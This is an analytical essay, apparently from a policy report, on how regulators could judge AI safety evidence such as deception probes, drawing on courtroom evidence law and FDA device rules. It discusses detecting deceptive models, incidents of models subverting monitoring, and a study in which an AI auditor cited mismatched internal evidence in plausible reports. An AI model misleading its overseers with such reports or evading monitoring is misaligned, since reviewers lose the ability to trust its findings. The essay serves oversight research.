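All the participants saw the evidence in a trial, so the experiment doesn't test the gatekeeper effect. It also can't show that 76 percent was too high, because an accurate scan should persuade jurors and the expert gave no accuracy figure. The effect of the cross-examination is hard to judge too. Participants who heard it convicted about as often as if there had been no scan, which is right if the scan is worthless but an overcorrection if it has some value.

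Smethurst, Wilson and Collins (2015), in *The Influence of fMRI Lie Detection Evidence on Jury Decision Making*, used the same story with 32 students in England and got the opposite result. Before discussion, 33 percent of those who read about the brain scan voted guilty, compared with 64 percent for the polygraph and 44 percent with neither. These differences could easily be due to chance. After discussion in groups of two to six, the figures were 17, 73 and 22 percent. They reported this later difference as statistically significant, but they counted the 32 people separately even though each group had agreed on one verdict. The 17 percent was two people out of 12, who must have been a single group of two. The study is too small to overturn the American result, but it is a reason to run a larger replication.

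Brain images do not seem to make neuroscientific evidence more persuasive. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* (Aono, Yaffe and Kober, 2019), a review that left out lie detection, concluded that they are no more persuasive than other neuroscientific evidence. In the four experiments in *Neuroimages as evidence in a mens rea defense* (2011), images likewise did not affect verdicts beyond the effect of spoken testimony about the brain.

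Irrelevant neuroscience is more of a worry. Aono and colleagues describe experiments in which people found bad explanations of psychological findings more satisfying when the explanations included neuroscience that explained nothing. Other researchers have replicated this result with much larger samples. If readers respond the same way to facts about a model's activations, merely mentioning such facts could make a weak safety argument seem better.

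### Internal evidence in AI-written audit reports

*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, July 2026) tested how evidence from inside a model affects an audit report. The auditor was a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B. For each of 60 passages from AI laws and policies, it had to report what the passage required and cite evidence for its findings.

The auditor always saw the passage, but Yoo varied the evidence that came with it. Surface evidence consisted of key sentences and notes drawn from the passage. White-box evidence came from inside another small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage, and included sparse-autoencoder features with readable labels. A hybrid package combined the two. In a shuffled control, the auditor received white-box evidence from a different passage and was not told.

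Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5 against answers that people had written beforehand. These are the averages:

| Evidence given to the auditor | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| White-box | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Hybrid | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Shuffled white-box | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

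Reports based on white-box evidence were about as correct as those based on surface evidence, but less useful and less closely tied to the text. Hybrid evidence produced the most useful reports. This may be because the hybrid packages held more material, about 23 items each compared with about three in the surface packages. The misuse scores exaggerate the difference from surface evidence, because the reviewers mainly looked for misuse of internal evidence, and the surface packages contained none.

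The most worrying result comes from the shuffled control, in which the auditor received internal evidence from another passage. It still cited 9.65 items per report, almost as many as the 10.13 it cited when the evidence came from the right passage. In 39 of the 60 shuffled reports, the reviewers rated correctness at 4 and misuse at 5. Only three of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. In one case, the auditor correctly identified a duty of confidentiality in a Chinese regulation but cited evidence about transparency from a different passage. Someone who checked only whether the finding sounded right would have missed the mistake.

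Yoo warns against treating internal labels as substantive evidence about policy. A label is only a short guess at what activates a feature, even though a feature labelled "transparency" may look like support for a finding about transparency. Yoo also copied activations from one prompt into another to test which ones affected Gemma's answers. Copying affected answers about whether a rule was binding in only a few layers, and the effect disappeared when Yoo changed the style of the prompt. No layer passed the test for answers about who held authority. The labels suggested a much broader grasp of policy than these results support.

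The task differs from a safety audit, where the activations of the audited model might be the main evidence. Here, the text of a law settles what the law requires, so Gemma's activations had little to add even when they came from the right passage. Both models are also small and date from 2024, and a stronger auditor might notice that the evidence did not match.

Yoo's study shows that an AI auditor can write a plausible report based on irrelevant internal evidence, which could mislead human readers. It did not test whether human auditors would be fooled, or how often. The people who scored the reports had the right answers and were looking for misused evidence.

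### Three possible remedies

The best evidence on remedies comes from mock trials that Schweitzer (2016) describes in *Communicating Forensic Science*. Of the participants, 904 read short summaries online, and 876 watched videotaped trials and deliberated in groups. The key evidence was either a bitemark or a fingerprint.

One remedy is to print beside each result the narrow claim the gatekeeper admitted it to support. The limit on overstatement already restricts what a developer may claim, but a reader may still draw the broader conclusion. In the mock trials, an expert who said that the defendant was definitely the source of the mark was more than three times as likely to get a guilty verdict as one who called it merely "consistent" with the defendant. That is good evidence that cautious wording reduces the weight people give a result, but the trials did not test a notice such as "admitted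 only to show that the probe did not fire on these transcripts", which would limit the scope of the claim as well as how confident it sounds.

Reporting error rates has less support. Schweitzer found that jurors relied on the expert's experience and certainty, and that whether anyone had scientifically tested the technique did not affect them overall. When the expert conceded that such identifications can be wrong, jurors became less confident in the bitemark evidence but somewhat more confident in the fingerprint evidence. Perhaps people who already trusted fingerprints took the concession as a sign of honesty. The expert conceded only that errors happen, so the experiment did not test the effect of reporting a numerical rate.

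Judges and lawyers may do no better. According to Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*, Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Margaret Bull Kovera found in 2019 that the reliability and validity of a psychological test did not influence how judges, lawyers or mock jurors evaluated the expert who had used it. By contrast, the 746 participants in the pooled data from Martire and colleagues found better evidence more persuasive. In some of those studies, though, the better expert was stronger in eight respects at once, which is easier to notice than a single poor error rate.

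A developer could make the rate harder to overlook by explaining what it means for the result. For the Goldowsky-Dill probe, the note might read, "In tests, this probe missed about 27 of every 100 deceptive responses, and researchers had prompted all 100." Yoo's study is a reason not to rely on such notes alone. Every item of evidence carried a caveat, and the instructions told the auditor to cite an item only if it directly supported a finding, but the auditor still cited the shuffled evidence.

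Commissioning a counter-case, in which someone argues that the system is unsafe, has better support. The cross-examination in the brain-scan study was a short counter-case, and it removed the scan's entire effect on verdicts. In Schweitzer's trials, forensic evidence in the defendant's favour had little influence on jurors at first, but after deliberation it mattered nearly as much as the expert's certainty. Decision-makers may therefore need to discuss a counter-case together, not just read it. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case wrote something close to a full counter-case but did not test how it affected decision-makers.

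The shuffled control could also help test these remedies on reviewers. An organisation could give some reviewers a safety case with the right probe results and others the same case with results from an unrelated model. If both groups were equally reassured, the reviewers would be responding to the presence of interpretability evidence and not to its content. Repeating the exercise with a narrow claim, an error rate or a counter-case attached would show which of these helps reviewers notice the difference between the right results and the unrelated ones.

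## How should a regulator use the distinction when it both screens and decides?

In a jury trial, the judge screens the evidence and the jury weighs it, but a regulator who reviews a developer's probe results usually does both. With no jury to protect from a misleading expert, the regulator could skip the screen, read everything, and give weak results little weight. American judges face nearly the same choice when they try a case without a jury, and some federal appeals courts have let them relax the screen without abandoning it.

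### Judges who keep the gate for themselves

In *United States v. Brown* (2005), the Eleventh Circuit said that a judge has less need to screen expert testimony when "keeping the gate only for himself". The Seventh Circuit agreed a year later in *In re Salem*, and a federal court in Illinois quoted its reasoning at length in *Whitchurch v. Canton Marine Towing Co., Inc* (2017). A judge sitting without a jury may hear the expert first and rule on reliability during the trial, then exclude or disregard the testimony if it fails Rule 702. In a later decision that an Indiana court quoted in *Hitachi Astemo Indiana, Inc v. XPO Logistics, LLC* (2022), the Seventh Circuit said that the judge must still rule on reliability "at some point".

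These rulings affect when the judge applies the standard, but some courts have gone further and claimed more freedom to admit testimony when there is no jury. Schachtman Law's *Art Historian Expert Testimony* criticizes such courts for generally not explaining why the standard should differ. The usual explanation is that judges may be harder to mislead than jurors, but in the experiment by Chorn and Kovera mentioned earlier, the validity of a psychological test made no difference to judges either.

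If a regulator weighed all evidence correctly, a screen would only save time. Suppose a deception probe has a 10 percent chance of working on the model under review. With the error rates used earlier, a negative result should lower the probability of deception from 10 percent to 9.1 percent. A regulator who excludes the result stays at 10 percent, but one who admits it and wrongly gives the probe a 60 percent chance of working ends at 4.6 percent. Excluding very weak reassurance therefore causes a much smaller error than overrating it can.

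The danger grows if the developer submits ten such probes. A regulator who weights each one correctly but treats them as independent will arrive at about 3.9 percent. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, the correct figure is still about 9 percent. A screen gives the developer a reason to validate one probe properly instead of submitting ten untested ones.

A regulator also has to find the flaws without help from an opposing lawyer. Afroze, in *Governing Algorithmic Evidence* (2026), contrasts *Daubert* with the EU AI Act. Judges apply *Daubert* only when a party challenges evidence in a particular case, whereas the Act makes companies meet requirements before they sell a high-risk system. Starting earlier partly makes up for the lack of an opposing lawyer, because the regulator can ask for a missing test before anyone relies on the model.

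### What agencies may hear and what they may rely on

Under the Administrative Procedure Act (5 U.S.C. 556(d)), a federal agency holding a formal hearing may receive any oral or documentary evidence, though it should exclude what is irrelevant, immaterial or unduly repetitious. The agency may issue an order only if "reliable, probative, and substantial evidence" supports the order. It can therefore hear unreliable evidence but can't base its decision on it.

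The Supreme Court took a similarly open approach in *Richardson v. Perales* (1971). Pedro Perales had claimed disability benefits for a back injury, and the agency rejected his claim largely on the basis of doctors' written reports. The doctors did not testify, so his lawyer could not cross-examine them, although he could have asked the agency to summon them. The Court held that the agency could rely on the reports. Justice Blackmun, who wrote *Daubert* 22 years later, gave reasons to trust these reports, including that the doctors were independent and had examined Perales themselves.

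*Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019) is closer to the problem of a secretive AI developer. Michael Biestek, a former construction worker, also wanted disability benefits. An expert testified that the economy had hundreds of thousands of jobs he could do, relying partly on her own surveys of employers. She refused to hand over the surveys because they were in confidential client files. Six justices held that her testimony could still count as substantial evidence. Justice Gorsuch dissented, objecting that the agency had relied on an expert who withheld her data.

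A developer who reports a probe's error rate but withholds the test data asks for similar trust. *Biestek* shows that an American agency may sometimes rely on such a report, but not that it should. The coding error in the Goldowsky-Dill study was found only because the researchers had published their code. A regulator that can demand the data has little reason to accept the error rate without it.

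"Substantial evidence" is also a weaker standard than it sounds. When courts review an agency's findings of fact, it means evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate. In *Biestek*, Justice Kagan repeated the old phrase "more than a mere scintilla" and said that the threshold is not high. The court does not decide whether the agency was right, so if reasonable people could disagree about the evidence, it could uphold either an approval or a refusal of the same model.

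Suppose a regulator finds that a model is probably honest because a deception probe did not fire, and the remaining probability of deception is 4.6 percent. A court might well uphold that finding. But 4.6 percent is 46 times the 0.1 percent limit used in earlier examples, so the ruling would not show that the model was safe enough to release.

### Two decisions about a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already uses the two steps for medical devices, under a rule that dates from 1978 (21 CFR 860.7). The FDA (2012) lets a manufacturer submit any form of evidence but relies only on "valid scientific evidence". It then decides whether that evidence as a whole gives "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective.

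Valid evidence under the rule includes well-controlled studies, partially controlled studies, trials without matched controls, well-documented case histories by qualified experts, and reports of significant human experience with a device already on sale. For reasonable assurance of safety, that evidence must also show that the probable health benefits outweigh the probable risks when people use the device as intended, with adequate directions and warnings, and that there is no unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

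If 300 patients use a device in a well-run study and none is seriously injured, the true rate of serious injury could still be as high as about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. This evidence is equally valid whatever the device does, but a 1 percent risk might be acceptable for a heart valve that keeps people alive and not for a device that removes wrinkles.

The rule defines valid evidence partly as evidence from which qualified experts can "fairly and responsibly" conclude that there is reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Taken literally, this definition would make a study valid only if it was already sufficient, and the second decision would be pointless. It makes more sense to read the definition as describing the kinds of evidence that experts can use to reach such a conclusion. A similar rule for AI could avoid the ambiguity by defining validity without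 mentioning the final decision.

The same features of a study can matter at both steps. The FDA's rule lists the essentials of a well-controlled trial, such as a suitable comparison group and precautions against bias. Under the rule, these essentials are also useful in judging how much weight to give other valid evidence. A trial without a control group can therefore pass the screen but count for less. The list also requires a test device with a standardised design and performance. An equivalent rule for AI would require the developer to test the probe on the version of the model it plans to release.

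### The same steps in AI rules

The European Union, Illinois and California have adopted rules or commitments about checking AI models. They divide the work differently.

| Rule | Who has to answer | What they have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Were the evaluations rigorous, and is the remaining risk acceptable? |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor | Has the developer complied with the law and its own framework? |
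| California SB 813 | A state agency | Is this organisation competent and independent enough to assess AI risks? |
| California AB 1405 | The auditor | What supports any claim that its methods are reliable, and what did the audit leave out? |

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that developers can sign to show compliance with the AI Act, comes closest to the FDA's two steps. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, commit to evaluations with internal validity (the test supports the conclusion drawn about the test setting), external validity (the result carries over to other settings), and reproducibility. External validity is close to what Blackmun called fit.

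Developers make a separate commitment to decide whether the remaining risks are acceptable. They set criteria in advance and allow a safety margin for uncertainty, including the chance that their evaluations missed something. They also have to explain to the EU's AI Office why they think the risks are acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that explanation. Under this code, a silent probe with an excellent test record could satisfy the first commitment and still leave too much uncertainty for the second. The weakness is that the developer makes both decisions before the AI Office checks them.

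Illinois focuses on whether developers do what they have promised. Its governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from requiring companies to document their risk processes to requiring them to show that those processes work as intended. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) says that the act's annual audits check whether companies comply with their own standards, and that New York dropped a similar requirement from its own law after months of negotiation.

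Under the engrossed bill, an earlier version of the Illinois Act, an auditor must report from 2028 onwards on whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a deception probe on 10,000 transcripts before each release. An auditor can check that the developer ran the probe on all 10,000, kept the full log and did not move the threshold. Passing those checks would resolve the first doubt about the probe in the earlier safety case, that someone had lost transcripts or misplaced the threshold. It would not show whether the probe could catch this model's lies. If the developer never promised to test that, it could pass the audit without doing so.

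The engrossed bill also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This resembles the limit on overstatement in Rule 702. If a developer announced that its model could not escape human control, and its only evidence was a probe that detected nothing, it might have to show that the claim was reasonable.

California's governor signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lists no later action. Under the law, a state agency has until January 2028 to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must disclose the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and the agency must consider their expertise and independence. This is like checking an expert's qualifications before a trial. Designation gives a reader some information about who did the verification,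 but under the law it is expressly not an endorsement of any model.

The bill's sponsors originally wanted certification to settle much more. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described a version that gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records another version in which certification created a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, so an injured person would have had to prove otherwise. The legislature dropped both. Under the enacted law, an audit done to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case when someone sues over harm from an AI system, so a court can consider the audit and decide how much it proves.

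The legislature also narrowed the definition of an audit. An earlier text, which a California Assembly committee analyzed, allowed an audit to assess a model against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted definition covers internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors who do this work. From 2029 they must register with the state and describe the basis for any claims they make that their methods are accurate, reliable or valid, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They must also report the limits of each audit and any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. A reader could use these disclosures to decide how much weight an audit deserves. But an auditor who makes no such claims apparently has no basis to describe, and the state does not have to find that the methods work.

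None of these rules requires anyone outside the company to decide, before release, that the evidence shows the model is safe enough. A regulator given that job would have to design the second step almost from scratch.

### Separate findings on reliability and sufficiency

One option is to require the regulator to write two findings. For the Goldowsky-Dill probe, the first might read, "We accept this probe as evidence about lies that researchers have instructed a model to tell. In a corrected test, it caught about 73 percent of them." The second might read, "The evidence as a whole does not show that the risk is within our limit, because nobody has shown that the probe detects lies the model has its own reasons to tell."

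A developer who reads both findings can see that rerunning the old test with more instructed lies would make the 73 percent more precise but would not help with the second finding. A single ruling that the evidence was "inadequate" would not show the developer what to do next. Separate findings also let the regulator reuse some of its work. It could apply the first finding to another developer's similar model after checking that the probe still works there, but it would need to decide the second again.

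Investigating evidence thoroughly could be expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news report republished by Senator Jerry McNerney's office, says that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in API credits. OpenAI provided the credits free, and METR used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. An agency that had to investigate every piece of evidence this thoroughly might approve or refuse very little. Without its own funding, it would also depend on the companies it was supposed to check.

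Another objection is that the two questions overlap. A probe can only be reliable for a particular purpose, so the regulator has to know the developer's claim before deciding whether the probe is reliable. That is true, but the regulator can still keep the test result sealed until it has decided. Judging the method before seeing the result makes it harder to excuse a weak method because its result is welcome. *In re Salem* lets a judge hear the expert before ruling on the method, which saves time but makes such excuses easier.

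The regulator should still be able to revise the finding after opening the file, because an alarm is itself some evidence that a probe works. The regulator should explain any revision in writing.

Making two findings also gives a disappointed developer two things to appeal, and officials may protect themselves with pages of standard wording. These drawbacks are acceptable for evidence that could change the decision. For other evidence, a line in the record is enough. Rules can also settle some rulings in advance. Afroze proposes that courts should presume AI evidence inadmissible if its maker has not supplied the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires, but treat a known, unaddressed bias as a matter of weight.

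### A lower bar for warnings

The FDA's device rule accepts weaker evidence of danger than of safety. Isolated case reports, random experience and reports without enough detail for scientific evaluation cannot show that a device is safe or effective, but the agency may use them to identify a device whose safety or effectiveness is questionable. Although a doctor's letter about one patient who did well proves almost nothing, a letter about one whose implant caught fire is a good reason to inspect the implant.

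The arithmetic supports the same approach to probes. If the regulator excludes a result with no alarm from the probe that has a 10 percent chance of working, it loses almost no information. But if it excludes an alarm from that probe, its estimate stays at 10 percent when the evidence justifies about 54 percent. A single rule that a method must be more likely than not to work would exclude both results.

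A broken probe may raise many false alarms. If this probe, when broken, fires on 20 percent of models instead of 1 percent, an alarm raises the probability only from 10 to about 14 percent. The regulator should therefore still screen alarms before acting on them, mainly for evidence that the probe rarely fires on harmless models. To rely on the absence of an alarm, it needs evidence that the probe detects the relevant lies.

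Some alarms will be false even then. If only 1 percent of models are deceptive, a model flagged by the better of these two probes has about a 9.5 percent chance of being deceptive. That may justify a week of further tests, but it would rarely justify a permanent ban. Acting on weak warnings makes sense only if the first response is minor and easy to reverse.

Courts are right to ask for stronger evidence when they decide whether someone must pay damages. Bexis (2010), a contributor to a blog by lawyers who defend drug and device makers, collected cases in which courts had excluded reports of adverse events, or expert opinions that relied on them, and stressed that the FDA's standards differ greatly from those in civil lawsuits. Schachtman Law's *Improper Reliance upon Regulatory Risk Assessments in Civil Litigation* similarly argues that agencies setting exposure limits often use "inspired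 guesswork" and unproven assumptions, so a plaintiff should not present their limits as proof of harm. Both blogs favour defendants, but their point is fair. It also means a regulator can act on a weak warning without declaring the developer guilty of anything.

Illinois's engrossed bill sets a fairly low bar for reporting incidents. A developer must tell the state within 72 hours of learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. These incidents include a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A probe alarm during ordinary use could contribute to such a belief, though it would probably need supporting evidence from the model's actions.

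The bill does two things to limit the number of reports that state officials must review. Officials must review reports from developers, but they may choose whether to review reports from the public. Deception also does not count as this kind of incident if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

That exception addresses a more serious problem than wasted time. If every alarm brought a penalty, developers would have a reason not to run probes at all. The exception lets them test a model for deception without reporting an incident each time they find it. A regulator deciding on a release would need more than this exception, because the developer could run sensitive probes privately and submit results only from those that raised no alarm. The regulator would have to require the tests in advance and ask for all the results, including those from probes the developer now considers too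 unreliable to submit.

### More evidence for worse harms

A regulator could also demand stronger evidence when the possible harm is greater. Suppose it will accept an expected loss of $1 million from deception in any one release, and assumes that a deceptive model would certainly cause the harm in question. If the model starts with a 10 percent probability of deception, the required evidence rises like this:

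| Possible harm | Highest acceptable probability of deception | Likelihood ratio needed | Lowest acceptable chance that a perfect detector works |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1% | 1/11 | 90.9% |
| $1 billion | 0.1% | 1/111 | 99.1% |
| $10 billion | 0.01% | 1/1,111 | 99.91% |

Each time the harm grows tenfold, the evidence has to be about ten times as strong. By Laplace's rule, a developer relying on one perfect detector would need 9 consecutive successful trials for the first row, 109 for the second and 1,109 for the third.

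This is the right direction, because a fixed standard would be needlessly strict for a model that sorts invoices or far too lenient for one that could help to build a weapon. But it applies to sufficiency, and a regulator could easily make the mistake of applying it to the screen as well. The six independent methods considered earlier could together reach 0.1 percent even though each had only a 60 percent chance of working. If the regulator refused to consider any method with less than a 99 percent chance, it would discard all six just when it most needed to combine evidence.

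Developers may object that no current evidence could meet the standard in the bottom row, so the rule would amount to a ban. For a model with unrestricted access to dangerous systems, a ban may be the right result. But developers can reduce the harm a model could do, for instance by restricting its access, and so move it to a higher row with a less demanding standard. The FDA's rule likewise lets the required evidence vary with a device's characteristics, its conditions of use, its warnings and restrictions, and how much experience people have had with it.

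Monitoring after release might also replace some of the evidence needed beforehand. The U.S. Code requires the FDA to consider whether controls after a device goes on sale can reduce the effectiveness data needed before sale, but this provision doesn't cover safety data. For an AI model, monitoring is a reasonable substitute if people can notice the harm and stop it in time, but a poor one if a single undetected action could cause most of the damage.

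A harder objection is that nobody can estimate the harm precisely. A regulator could block a model by imagining a large enough disaster, and a developer could get one through by imagining a small one. Broad categories would leave less room for argument. Device law has three classes, according to Lexaris's September 2026 copy of the regulations. Class I devices need only general controls, such as record-keeping and registration, while class III devices need FDA approval before sale. An AI regulator could set similar classes by what a model can do and what it can access, which are easier to check than the harm from a hypothetical catastrophe. Disputes would remain at the boundaries between classes, and the classes would need frequent revision as models improved.

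### Room for new methods

A strict screen can discourage researchers from developing better methods. The best probes of 2026 work much better than those of 2025, and a regulator that had fixed its list of approved techniques in 2025 would have excluded them. Developers have little reason to pay for a new method if the regulator will ignore its results until other people have used it for years.

California's rules could have a mild version of this effect. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where appropriate ones exist. This requirement resembles the "general acceptance" test that the Supreme Court abandoned in *Daubert*. An auditor might choose a familiar test over a better new probe because only the familiar test has a published standard. SB 813 partly guards against this by requiring the state to review its criteria regularly and revise them as technology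 and practice change.

A regulator could go further and admit a new method in stages. At first, it would use only the method's alarms, after checking that the method rarely raises one on harmless models. The developer would record the results with no alarm but get no credit for them. Once researchers had tested the method on varied lies, including some that the model told without being asked to, the regulator could start to count the absence of an alarm as evidence of safety.

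The record of cases where a method detected no deception would not be enough to validate it, because people may never learn whether a model that seemed honest was deceiving them. Most of the validation would have to come from models whose lies researchers can confirm. The regulator could publish the kinds of test that a method must pass, to give researchers a target. It should keep some of the test models secret, or developers may build probes that pass the published tests but detect little deception outside them.
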